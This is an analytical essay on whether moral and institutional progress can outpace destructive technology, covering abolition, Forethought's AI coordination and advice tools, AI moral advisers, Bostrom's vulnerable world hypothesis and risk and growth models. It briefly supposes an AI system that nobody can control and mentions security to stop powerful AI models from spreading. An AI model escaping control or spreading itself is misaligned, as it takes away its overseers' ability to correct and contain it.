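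Britain's campaign against the slave trade is also an imperfect model for controlling weapons. Britain had the world's strongest navy and could bully weaker states, which nobody can safely do to a nuclear power. Slave ships were large and needed ports and buyers. When one got past the patrols, hundreds of people suffered terribly, but the campaign could continue, whereas a single engineered pathogen that got past similar controls might do too much damage for anyone to try again.

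### Progress by whose standard?

Calling any of this progress assumes a standard. If the standard is inclusiveness, a society that becomes more inclusive has progressed by definition, but someone who places more value on loyalty or tradition has no reason to see that as an improvement. Gibbard, in a review of *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, writes that vast progress over recent centuries "seems undeniable". Most people would agree about slavery, the clearest case, but that doesn't settle which standard to use in harder cases.

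Brownstein and Kelly are sympathetic to Buchanan and Powell but question their account of moral progress. They think concern for family, friends and neighbourhood is part of a good life, and cite a study of about 1.5 million people in 166 countries which found strong social relationships "virtually necessary" for high happiness. The large states and global markets that helped inclusive values spread may have weakened those relationships. If so, the same change could be progress by one standard and decline by another. They also object that Buchanan and Powell count a change as moral progress only if it came from explicit moral reasoning, which would exclude cases where people became more tolerant simply by imitating their neighbours.

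The objection is less of a problem for the argument against fixed moral limits, which requires only that people have become more inclusive, whether or not that is good. The comparison with destructive capability requires knowing only whether a change makes people less likely to cause or permit a catastrophe. Greater inclusiveness does not always have that effect. Concern for farm animals has little bearing on nuclear war, and an ideology that promises paradise to all humanity is inclusive in its aims but may be extremely dangerous.

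### Gains that depend on security

Buchanan and Powell describe inclusive morality as a luxury good because it becomes widespread and stable only where people are fairly safe and prosperous. They say its spread roughly coincides with the rise in productivity that began in Britain and western Europe in the mid-eighteenth century. Pinker doubts that affluence caused the eighteenth-century humanitarian reforms, because English incomes hardly grew until the nineteenth century. Physical security might still have contributed to those reforms.

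Gains that depend on security can be lost when security is lost, and according to Buchanan and Powell a false belief in danger is enough to undo them. For our distant ancestors, trusting a dangerous stranger could be fatal, while fearing a harmless one meant only a lost opportunity. People are therefore quick to see threats, and leaders can exploit this. A teachers' manual in Nazi Germany told schools to teach the Golden Rule, but to make clear that it applied only to "racial comrades". Fear can also create a real danger, when one group arms in self-defence and its neighbours think it is preparing to attack.

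This is the most serious weakness in the case for relying on norms, because new weapons are themselves a reason for fear. Growing destructive capability may erode the tolerance people need to live with it safely.

The history of abolition gives this worry some support. In 1792 the House of Commons voted to end the slave trade gradually, but the Lords stalled. War with France and fear of revolution made reform look dangerous, and the campaign lost most of its momentum for about a decade. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 while still at war, though the victory at Trafalgar in 1805 had made a French invasion much less likely. The fifteen-year delay was dreadful for the people on the ships, but it did not prevent Parliament from eventually abolishing the trade.

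Pinker accepts that the trends he describes could reverse. Asked what might cause this, he mentioned a dictator with a new ideology and a fanatic with a stray nuclear weapon. He thought it "almost a philosophical question" whether an attack by one such person would count against the claim that the world is becoming less violent. It might not, if the claim is about how most people behave. Even then, the safety of people in the target city would depend on whether some institution had kept the weapon out of the fanatic's hands.

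## The case that AI could speed up moral and institutional change

An institution can keep a weapon from a fanatic only if it is working before the fanatic can get one. Britain took decades to curb drink-driving and to suppress the slave trade. Some writers think AI could speed up such changes. They point out that a technology's dangerous and protective uses need not arrive in a fixed order, and they propose developing the protective ones sooner.

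### Changing the order of inventions

In the early 2010s, the AI risk researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon called this strategy differential intellectual progress. It means prioritizing work that reduces risk over work that increases it, so that research on AI safety, for example, outpaces research on AI capability. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) extends the idea to philosophy, social science and institutions for cooperation. One example is an imaginary medieval society that develops technology so quickly that it almost reaches general AI. The society's beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly too, but it would have missed the centuries in which real societies became wiser.

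On this view, the important thing is how much a society learns for each increase in its power. That makes many apparently good things hard to judge. Education speeds up technology as well as wisdom. Better forecasting might help governments prepare for a danger or win an arms race. Even reflection can backfire if only cautious people stop to reflect, because the least cautious will then take the lead.

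*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, turns this general advice into a programme for building software. It urges people who worry about existential risk (human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) to speed up the development of particular AI tools that reduce it. It suggests that perhaps 30% of the people working on existential risk should already be doing this.

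Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) favors speeding up helpful tools over slowing down dangerous work, mainly because it's easier. Preventing an invention requires everyone capable of making it to hold back, whereas a single group can build a useful tool without anyone's permission. Building helpful tools also provokes less opposition. But a single group can speed up a dangerous tool just as easily, so the argument supports working on helpful tools but doesn't show that protection will outpace destructive capability.

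Forethought doesn't expect to bring any important tool forward by decades, because companies will eventually build most things people will pay for. It thinks the gain might be weeks or months for tools with an obvious market, and perhaps years for neglected ones. Suppose amateurs will be able to make a dangerous virus 24 months from now, and a system for screening orders of the necessary DNA will be ready six months later. If the chance of an attack is 2% in each of the six unprotected months, the risk over the whole period is about 11%. A perfect screening system that arrived seven months earlier would remove that risk.

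In this invented example, a gain of three months would not change which of the two capabilities comes first, but it would still cut the risk to about 6%. The length of the gap matters more than the order, although the order matters most when a single event could decide the outcome. For example, if a company trains an AI system that nobody can control, a safety method discovered a month later may be useless.

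The gain may also disappear. Other companies might have built the same tool anyway, or a new generation of AI models might make it obsolete, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. Forethought replies that even a brief lead can be vital if it comes at a crucial time. This is true, but timing the lead well requires luck or a good guess about when that time will be. Forethought also accepts that automating safety research could speed up AI in general, and would count that as a drawback.

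### Understanding, agreement and defence

Forethought's tools would help people understand a danger, agree on a response or carry it out. The tools for understanding include forecasting systems, automated fact-checkers and AI that helps with moral philosophy. Rival governments that trusted the same forecasts might find it easier to agree on what to prepare for. Such tools could shorten the response lag wherever ignorance causes it. They would have done less to speed up the abolition of the slave trade, because MPs knew what the trade involved years before they abolished it.

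Coordination tools are for cases where people know what is wrong but cannot reach or enforce an agreement. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes negotiations in which each party tells an AI delegate what it wants. The delegates talk to a neutral AI mediator, which can hear secrets from each side without passing them on. The mediator searches for deals that all the parties might like, and the delegates take the proposals back to them. This might find bargains that tired diplomats miss, but Forethought concedes that parties will sometimes still gain by lying to the mediator.

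Verification could matter more for weapons. If a government wanted to prove that it was keeping a treaty without revealing its military secrets, it could join with its rival to appoint an AI auditor and agree on the questions. The auditor would examine the government's records, request anything that seemed missing, and report its answers to both sides, along with an assessment of how far its access could be trusted. The operators would then delete the records from the auditor's servers. Reliable verification would give states some reassurance even with no superior power above them, which Elias thought they lacked. Forethought thinks the most useful versions are technically difficult, since both sides would need extremely good reasons to trust the machine.

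Tools for particular risks include automated research on AI safety, stronger computer security to stop powerful AI models from spreading, and systems that detect new epidemics early. These tools could help protect against growing destructive capability, but they are hard to count as moral progress because they could work without any change in people's dispositions or norms.

People who want a tool sooner could start by gathering data for it. A system that warns people of bad decisions needs a record of past bad decisions to learn from, and a good test of its performance gives developers a target. Supporters could also write scaffolding, the software that lets an AI model use other programs or work through a task in stages. They could persuade companies and governments to give the tool more computing power, which will matter more as AI does more of the research. Finally, they could encourage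 adoption by designing a better interface, earning users' trust or preparing an institution to use the tool when it is ready.

Adoption may well be the hardest part of using AI to speed up institutional change. Forethought expects businesses to take up coordination tools for commercial reasons, and governments and diplomats to be slower. So even if these tools arrive before the destructive capabilities they could protect against, wealthy private groups might learn to coordinate years before the public bodies that are supposed to restrain them.

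### Questions and warnings for individuals

In 2026 Forethought published a series of more detailed designs. The overview, *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), presents them as ways to avoid unforced errors and acknowledges that deep disagreements about values might remain. *Design Sketches* (2026) covers tools for individuals, which it calls "angels-on-the-shoulder". Some would simply supply better information, such as a news feed that users would still be glad to have read weeks later, or a briefing before a difficult decision.

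Reflection scaffolding is an automated coach. It would first agree with the user on what sort of help they wanted, then build a profile of their concerns and habits, encrypted and stored on their own device. With their permission, it might also use video to judge their mood. It would let the user do most of the talking, and occasionally ask a question, repeat something they had said or challenge a claim that seemed wrong. It would try to help them separate what they want from what they think they ought to want. The user and the coach could then plan a small experiment and a later check on how it went. The coach would refer anyone in a mental health crisis to an expert.

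A "guardian angel" would run all the time, without the user having to consult it. It would read recent messages, document changes, the user's calendar and their earlier commitments. One set of programs would look for legal, financial, ethical or personal risks, and another for signs that the user was tired, hurried or upset. Depending on how serious the problem seemed, the system might do nothing, show a discreet mark on the screen, ask a question or give a full warning. It might offer to rewrite an angry email, delay it or show it to a colleague first. With the user's permission, it could also alert somebody they trust.

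Forethought judged in January 2026 that nothing in this design was obviously out of reach, but that the system would have to be very reliable or people would find it annoying. If a user sends 1,000 messages a week and would regret one of them, a system that catches 90% of regrettable messages and wrongly flags 2% of the others will give about 20 false warnings and roughly one correct one. Most people would soon turn it off. A bank that checks only its largest trades would get far fewer false warnings, and Forethought suggests starting in fields like finance, law and healthcare, where a mistake can be expensive.

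A more awkward problem with the coach is that people need to be fairly open to change before they will use it, and many of those who would gain most have fixed beliefs. Forethought is particularly worried about decision-makers in governments and AI companies, whose blind spots can affect everyone else.

### Who supplies the values

Savulescu and Persson doubted that people could build devices to make later generations more moral, yet Savulescu has helped to design two AI systems for moral improvement, both older than today's chatbots. *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence* (Savulescu and Maslen, 2015) describes a program that would watch for physical and environmental conditions that distort moral judgement, tell users about their biases and advise them on what to do. Users would choose and rank their own values. Savulescu and Maslen thought this avoided a common objection to moral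 enhancement, that nobody can agree on a single account of right action.

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) develop the idea in more detail in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*. They borrowed from the philosopher Roderick Firth, who explained moral statements by how an ideal observer would react. Firth's observer knows all non-moral facts, can consider them all at once, and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. The artificial adviser would imitate much of this, but would take its moral standards from the user. Someone who cared about animals could ask it to suggest a restaurant, and it would gather the facts, rank the choices by that standard and recommend the best. People who couldn't state their principles could answer questions about particular cases, and the adviser would work out rules from their answers. Others might pick a ready-made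 version, such as a Catholic adviser whose standards came from Catholic experts.

Giubilini and Savulescu also wanted their AI adviser to help governments. In the 1990s, outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria killed many more people but did not. An adviser could compare the likely effects of each disease and suggest the most effective response that still respected privacy and freedom. This example matters more than the restaurant one because governments could save lives quickly by better applying the values they already hold.

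An AI adviser that took all its values from the user would serve a psychopath as well as it served anyone else. Giubilini and Savulescu would therefore have experts add basic filters so that it never advised killing or stealing. They admit that it would be unreliable in the rare cases where killing might be justified, such as defending other people, but say that it would still be useful for everyday decisions. Those rare cases are the important ones for destructive capability, however. An adviser that cannot discuss when to kill has little to offer a president deciding whether to order a missile strike. Giubilini and Savulescu hope that later versions could handle some of these exceptions.

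Michał Klincewicz thought Savulescu and Maslen's program would have too little influence on its users. His *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement* (2016) proposes a machine that would give users arguments based on moral theories such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics. Its values would come from philosophy, and users who respond to reasons might change their own. Giubilini and Savulescu also expected some change. If their AI adviser advised a utilitarian to give away half their income, that person might give a third, or might decide that they weren't really a utilitarian.

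Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers thought that users of such advisers would still be too passive. Someone who states their values and receives an answer may never learn how those values led to it, and may have little reason to question them. They proposed a system that *AI as IA* (2025) describes as a Socratic interlocutor. The user would give a first opinion, and the system would ask for reasons, check the facts and point out vague terms or contradictions. It might mention that most people disagree, or that the user is too tired to decide well. Nobody would enter a list of values in advance, and the user would make the final decision.

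This is the most attractive design for teaching people to think, but it could not be as neutral as Lara and Deckers hoped. Its designers would still have to decide which assumptions it should challenge and which experts it should learn from. Lara and Deckers also accepted that it would not directly motivate anyone to act on a better judgement, though they hoped good arguments might do so indirectly.

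Forethought's guardian angel is judged by what the user will endorse later. This standard suits people whose values are unclear or changing, which *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* identifies as a problem for the earlier designs. But a persuasive system can influence what the user later endorses. If it talks someone out of going to a protest, their relief a month later doesn't show that staying at home was right. The risk grows as the system knows more about its user, and *AI as IA* notes that the philosophers' proposals even involve monitoring brain states.

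Users might also come to depend on good advice without getting better at judging for themselves. *Limitations of Computational Morality* cites Sven Nyholm's argument that it is easier to act intelligently with AI than to become more intelligent by using it. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) worry about lost skills, and want AI advisers to inspire people to act morally instead of just telling them what to do. Which design works best has to be tested. In one comparison, *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026), a Socratic persona was stronger in some respects than in others.

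### Better tools for bad ends

Forethought acknowledges that people can make decisions that they endorse but that are bad for the world. It still thinks the world is better off if people generally decide well by their own standards. That seems right for ordinary mistakes, which few people want to make. It is much less reassuring when someone has thought carefully and still wants to release a virus, since a system that caught their careless errors would make the attack more likely to succeed.

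Tools for coordination have a similar weakness. Small groups with clear interests already organise more easily than the general public. Forethought warns that confidential tools could help AI companies collude against everyone else, or help a few people plan a coup. Mistrust among plotters helps protect governments, and confidential monitoring could remove that mistrust. Automated agreements might also weaken people's ordinary reasons to behave well. A trader who needs a good reputation today may not need one when software guarantees every deal, so an institution that improved conduct in one way could slowly damage the dispositions that good conduct depends on.

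Forethought replies that somebody will probably build these tools anyway, and that careful people should influence how the tools work and who gets them. It thinks some uses have little potential for abuse, such as open group discussions or widely available software that finds weaknesses in an organisation's rules. This is a good reason to work on the design of coordination tools but a weaker reason to hurry, and Forethought itself is wary of speeding up such tools in general.

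The danger is greatest with commitment tools, which let people credibly bind themselves to a future action. Two countries could use them to make disarmament promises credible, but a blackmailer could do the same with a threat, and rivals might race to issue their threats first. Forethought also worries about lock-in, in which humanity commits itself to certain choices before it is wise enough to make them. An AI-enforced treaty could keep the yearly risk of catastrophe low for a long time only if its members found it very hard to break, and it would be just as hard to break if its terms turned out to be a mistake.

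## The case that moral improvement cannot be enough

Even quick and widespread moral improvement might not reach everyone. If anyone could destroy a city and 99.99% of people would never do it, about 800,000 people still might. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of this argument.

### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks we have avoided drawing a black ball by luck rather than care.

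Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb in which people are no worse than they are now. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. To persuade other physicists to keep quiet, Szilard would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret further. Governments could have closed physics departments and confiscated glass and batteries, but they would probably have lost some cities before anyone supported such measures.

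Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary as widely as they do today. Some people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or something equally bad. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

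A weapon can be a black ball without being extremely easy to make if it is destructive enough. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could use that year to make a pathogen that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he had yet to see a data series showing small groups becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computers. He also worried that planning around unlikely extremes produces bad policy. This is a fair challenge to anyone who says a black ball is close, and answering it requires evidence about how fast destructive capability is spreading. It does not affect the conditional claim about what would happen if such a technology arrived.

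### How much better motives would help

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing individuals much more effectively, and governing the world much more effectively. He expects little from changing motives in the easy-nukes case. If one willing person is enough to cause the disaster, the number of willing people has to fall to zero.

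He suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. He treats it as roughly equally likely that the technology would let an average person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. That range covers about four powers of ten, and halving the number of attackers is a change of only 0.3 of a power of ten, or 7.5% of the range. By the same rough arithmetic, a hundredfold reduction in attackers would remove about half the risk, so a very large moral change would still be very worthwhile.

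Better motives would help more when only a few states can do the harm. Bostrom imagines a nuclear technology that lets whichever side strikes first escape almost unharmed. Two rivals might then go to war out of fear, even if neither wanted to. The danger would be much smaller if they felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Changing the attitudes of a few governments is difficult, but easier than changing those of every potential mass murderer.

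He is more pessimistic about harms like climate change, where billions of people each do a little damage. He imagines an action that would devastate civilisation if half of humanity took it, and guesses that a private gain of less than 1% of income might tempt that many. If people became altruistic enough to forgo gains of up to 2%, this would prevent disaster only when the gain was between 1% and 2%. This seems too pessimistic, because a modest change in motives can have a large effect if it leads to a new institution. People who would voluntarily give up 2% of their income might also vote to tax the harmful action.

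### A model of yearly risk

A simple formula shows how good motives can lose to growing numbers:

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − ps)^N

Here N is the number of actors able to cause a catastrophe, p is the chance that a given actor tries in a given year, and s is the chance that safeguards fail to stop an attempt. Each actor therefore has a chance ps of causing a catastrophe that year, and the chance that none does is (1 − ps)^N.

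The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose each actor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying in a given year, and safeguards fail 1% of the time, so ps is 0.00001.

| Able actors (N) | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1% |
| 10,000 | about 10% |
| 100,000 | about 63% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% |

When the yearly risk is small, it is roughly N × p × s, so a hundredfold cut in p offsets a hundredfold increase in N. If N doubles every two years, it grows a hundredfold in about 13 years, so a single moral transformation that made everyone a hundred times less likely to attempt a catastrophe would offset only that much growth. To hold the risk steady by moral change alone, p would have to fall by about 29% every year. By comparison, drink-driving's share of British road deaths took ten years to fall by 42%, even with police enforcement.

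A destructive act need not be malicious. Bostrom and others describe a "unilateralist's curse": when many people share good aims and any of them can act alone, the one who misjudges the situation most badly is likely to act. A scientist might publish a dangerous method because they sincerely believe openness will help defenders. Making this scientist kinder would not prevent the mistake, but better judgement or a habit of consulting colleagues might.

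The formula also treats the actors as independent, which is unrealistic. Attackers copy one another, and Bostrom expects more people to be drawn to the idea of destroying a city once somebody has done it. Safeguards can also fail together. With 100,000 actors and the same chances as before, there would be about 100 attempts a year. If safeguards failed separately for each attempt, the chance of at least one success in a year would be 63%. If every attempt faced the same safeguard, which stopped all attacks in 99 years out of 100 and none in the other, that chance would be about 1%, but the bad year would have about 100 successful attacks. The shared safeguard would be better if one attack were enough to end civilisation, but much worse if civilisation could survive ten attacks but not fifty.

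### Institutions can do more than improve motives

Moral change mainly lowers p. Institutions can also lower p, by deterring people, but they can reduce N and s as well. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. That would lower N. Systems that detect attacks early or limit their damage would lower s. Cutting each of the three numbers tenfold would cut the risk a thousandfold, which would offset about 20 years of growth if N still doubles every two years. A lasting limit on N would help much more, because it would stop the growth instead of offsetting it once.

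How far s can fall depends on whether attack or defence is easier. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that attackers have the advantage in biology, where a disease can spread long before anyone develops a cure, and in critical infrastructure, where they need to find only one weakness. It recommends spreading technologies that favour defence and restricting those that favour catastrophic attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology, which would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developing AI for defence can also speed up attack, sometimes unpredictably.

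### Prevention and tyranny

Bostrom rejects a general halt to technology as unrealistic and extremely damaging, though he favours delaying particular dangerous inventions. He therefore turns to policing and global governance for general protection. Policing would have to stop individuals whom no punishment could deter. Global governance would have to stop states from using terrible weapons and ensure that every state policed its own territory, since one careless state could endanger everyone.

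Bostrom illustrates extreme policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI interprets the recordings in real time. If it detects suspicious activity, it sends the recording to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and people watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom calculates that, at about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output.

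The obvious objection is that this invites tyranny. Bostrom admits that such surveillance could help despots prevent rebellions, or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. A world government controlled by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He adds that better surveillance within states could make wars between them more likely. He concludes only that the possibility of a black ball is one reason for stronger policing and global governance, not that we should build the Panopticon.

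Waiting for clear evidence of a black ball would avoid these dangers for now, but such a system would take years to build and the warning might come only days ahead. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He accepts that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", even if nobody intended to activate it. One protection would be to require several independent parties to approve its use. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests using AI monitors and wiping their memories. This might protect privacy well, but it would not stop a government from changing the definition of suspicious activity.

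Suppose surveillance cut the yearly risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%, but created a 0.5% yearly risk of permanent tyranny. The chance of escaping both for a century would rise from about 37% to 55%. If the yearly risk of tyranny were above 0.9%, surveillance would do more harm than good, assuming permanent tyranny is as bad as the catastrophe. Nobody can estimate these risks precisely enough to know whether a real system would do more harm than good. The risks would depend partly on the character of the few people in charge, so strong institutions would make moral improvement more important in that group, even if they made it less important in everyone else.

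### Leaving the time of perils

If the annual risk of catastrophe stays constant, however low it is, catastrophe is almost certain eventually. Permanent survival is possible only if the risks in all future years add up to a finite amount. If the risk is 1% this year and falls by 5% each year, the yearly risks add up to 20%, which gives about an 82% chance of surviving indefinitely.

A slower decline in annual risk may not be enough. If the risk is 1% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the yearly risks add up without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain. But civilisation would have an 87% chance of lasting a million years, which should satisfy most people.

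Sagan's idea of a time of perils implies that existential risk will fall if we survive the dangerous period. David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, asks why anyone should expect this. He uses a model in which risk stays high for some number of centuries and then drops. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, we could expect only about four more centuries. If it instead fell to 0.1% per century after two centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 16 extra centuries of human life. Thorstad's text gives 160, but his formula and table give that figure only if the later risk is 0.01%. If the dangerous period lasted twenty centuries and the later risk was 0.1%, the same cut would be worth less than half a century. The value of reducing risk now therefore depends heavily on whether the risk will soon become very low.

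In a later version, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad again argues that appeals to growing wisdom lack a mechanism. Sagan and the philosopher Toby Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad says they explain little about what this means, why it should happen or how it would reduce the risk so much. Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience and unity, even if individuals do not. Thorstad replies that a country with 5% of the world's population already cares about 5% of humanity. Uniting it with everyone else would multiply the number of people it cares about by at most twenty, and he thinks the risk has to fall by far more than that. He also doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are.

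The figure of twenty is too low for most countries, since only India and China have more than 5% of the world's population. For Britain, the factor would be over 100. More importantly, unity could reduce risk without making anyone care more about others. A world with one government would have no rival states to start a nuclear war, though it might still have civil wars. Thorstad's example is a stronger objection to the hope that unity would stop a lone attacker, who does not care how many people the government represents.

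Thorstad's general complaint is still fair, since people who rely on wisdom should say what would produce it and how quickly. However, he explicitly sets aside the possibility that AI could end the time of perils, because it raises questions too difficult for one paper. His argument therefore shows that supporters of AI-assisted moral and institutional change still have to explain how it would reduce the risk and by how much, but not that such change would be too weak.

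### Whether richer societies buy enough safety

Economic growth might supply a mechanism that does not require people to become any wiser or kinder. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019), Leopold Aschenbrenner models a society that divides its workers and scientists between consumption and safety. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × C^ε × H^(−β)

where δ̄ is a constant, C is total consumption and H is the total output of safety measures, such as laboratory protection. The exponent ε is how strongly consumption raises the risk, and β is how strongly safety lowers it. In one of Aschenbrenner's illustrations, ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3. If consumption doubles, safety output must then grow about two and a half times to keep the risk unchanged.

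As people get richer, each extra purchase matters less to them, while staying alive to enjoy what they have matters more. They therefore choose to spend a growing share of their resources on safety, even if they are selfish and impatient. Risk may rise at first and then fall, as some economists think pollution does. The result depends on the exponents:

- If ε is less than β, risk falls as the economy grows, even if safety's share of resources stays fixed.
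- If ε is somewhat greater than β, a fixed share leads to disaster. Shifting resources into safety can drive the risk towards zero, but only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough. Otherwise the risk levels off above zero and catastrophe eventually follows.
- If ε is much greater than β, research cannot keep up and catastrophe is inevitable whatever society does.

Aschenbrenner thought the middle case most likely, but his evidence was sparse and he found the last one "surprisingly possible".

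Thorstad objects that the main dangers come from new technology, not from consumption. He adds that safety research can itself be dangerous, since a machine for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. In a rewritten version of the paper, Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make technology the source of the danger. The equation becomes

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that society allows itself. It gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky process. In their illustration α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and society goes on consuming only as much as before, x halves and the risk also halves. A society that consumed everything it could would see its risk double.

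Long-term survival is possible in this model only if β is greater than α and the value of extra consumption again falls quickly enough. Starting from a yearly risk of about 0.1% today, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustrative simulation gives roughly a 65% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe for good. The risk eventually falls by only about 0.4% a year, so it takes around 170 years to halve. If β is no greater than α, society can avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to nothing, which they count as another way of destroying civilisation. A black ball with no affordable defence would put us in that position.

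Stopping technological growth would not solve the problem, because existing dangerous technologies would still pose a risk every year. In the latest version of their paper (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high, partly because growth brings protective technologies sooner.

This is a better answer to Thorstad than an appeal to wisdom, but it relies on a single planner who chooses the best level of safety for everyone and acts on it immediately. Thorstad points out that real countries have a reason to leave the expense to one another, since each would benefit from the others' spending. They also take time to respond. A society could be rich enough to want safety and have the technology to provide it, but still suffer a catastrophe while its governments negotiated over who should pay.

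## Whether violence has declined

The society in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model can become safer as it gets richer. Europeans have recorded killings for about 800 years while getting much richer, and Pinker thinks nearly every kind of violence declined over that time as states, trade and education restrained people. His claim covers both homicide and war, but the evidence for each is very different because homicides are common enough to count every year, while wars are rare and a few of them account for most of the deaths.

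### Homicide in Europe

Historians estimate medieval homicide rates from surviving court records and a guess at the population. In *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*, the criminologist Manuel Eisner (2003) gives the example of London, where royal judges in 1278 asked about every killing since their last visit 25 years earlier. Their clerks recorded 145. If about 40,000 people lived in the city, roughly 15 in every 100,000 were killed each year.

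Eisner collected about 390 such estimates from more than 90 publications. Some came from coroners' reports on bodies, most from records of people tried in court, and others from lists of suspects, including people whom a town had banished. For recent centuries he used national statistics. His averages for western Europe are:

| Period | Killings per 100,000 people per year | Number of estimates |
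|---|---|---|
| 13th and 14th centuries | 32 | 76 |
| 15th century | 41 | 25 |
| 16th century | 19 | 76 |
| 17th century | 11 | 107 |
| 18th century | 3.2 | 65 |
| 19th century | 2.6 | mostly national statistics |
| 20th century | 1.4 | national statistics |

Homicide declined at different times in different places. The average Scandinavian homicide rate fell from 24 in the early seventeenth century to 0.7 in the late eighteenth, while Italy's was still 12 in the third quarter of the nineteenth. Most countries reached their lowest rates around 1950, after which rates rose somewhat. Human Progress' *Homicide rates have declined dramatically over the centuries* puts the current western European rate at around 1.

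Better medicine explains some of the decline in homicide. In mid-nineteenth-century New York, about half of homicide victims lived for more than a day after the attack, and modern doctors could save most people who survive that long. But even if modern medicine had halved the medieval rate of 32, that rate would still be eleven times the twentieth-century average. Medicine also did little for the wounded until the late nineteenth century, by which time most of the decline had already happened.

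Missing records probably make the decline look smaller than it was. One comparison of sources for Amsterdam suggested that as few as 10% of killings brought a suspect to court, and courts later became more efficient.

### How good are the medieval figures?

In *Hard numbers?* (2021), the historians Schwerhoff, Seebröker and colleagues examined Eisner's expanded database and concluded that nobody had yet proved a decline in violence since the late Middle Ages. England, the best-documented country, has no usable records from about 1350 to 1559. Towns are also heavily over-represented. More than 95% of people in early modern Sweden and Finland lived in the countryside, but the longest data series there come from a few towns.

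Population estimates can be badly wrong. The database gave the English county of Hertfordshire a homicide rate of 17.4 per 100,000 people in the early seventeenth century, based on an old estimate that at most about 12,000 people lived there. Later research suggests about 58,000, which would reduce the rate to 3.6. The Swedish town of Vadstena reached a rate of 120 in the mid-seventeenth century, when it had only about 400 residents, so one killing every two years would have been enough to produce that rate.

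Defenders of the long decline reply that with hundreds of estimates, errors should roughly cancel out unless they all point the same way. Schwerhoff and his co-authors found that many do point the same way, because researchers tended to trust high medieval figures and dismiss low ones as incomplete. The historian Carl Hammer had six years of coroners' records for fourteenth-century Oxford, but left out the first and last years because they contained few killings. The other four years gave a rate of 110 in a town of about 6,000 people. In Nuremberg, another historian dropped every year without a recorded killing and got rates of at least 20. Adding back the years that had records of other crimes lowers the average to 7.5.

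Eisner, Brown and colleagues later mapped 355 killings from coroners' inquests in London, York and Oxford. Independent on Saturday's *Medieval England's murder hot spots revealed in new 'killer map'* (2025) reports that Eisner still puts Oxford's rate at the high figure of about 100.

Schwerhoff and colleagues accept that killing seems to have become rarer in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries in several well-documented places, including Amsterdam, Stockholm, Frankfurt and parts of England. However, part of Stockholm's later decline in recorded killings is due to a legal change in 1734, when Sweden stopped treating some fatal accidents as manslaughter.

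Their criticism makes the early figures doubtful, but even if the true medieval average was only a third of Eisner's, it was still nearly eight times the twentieth-century rate. If most of the reliable evidence of decline comes from about 200 years, the criticism also makes the large drop in killing look faster than one spread over seven centuries.

### The American murder rate

The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) reports that US police recorded 18.1% fewer murders in 2025 than in 2024. The rate was 4.1 per 100,000 people, tied with 1955 and 1956 for the lowest since the FBI's estimates began in 1936. According to Michigan Public's *U.S. murder rate approaches a record low* (2026), health records, which count a broader category of homicide, show slightly lower rates for a few years in the 1950s.

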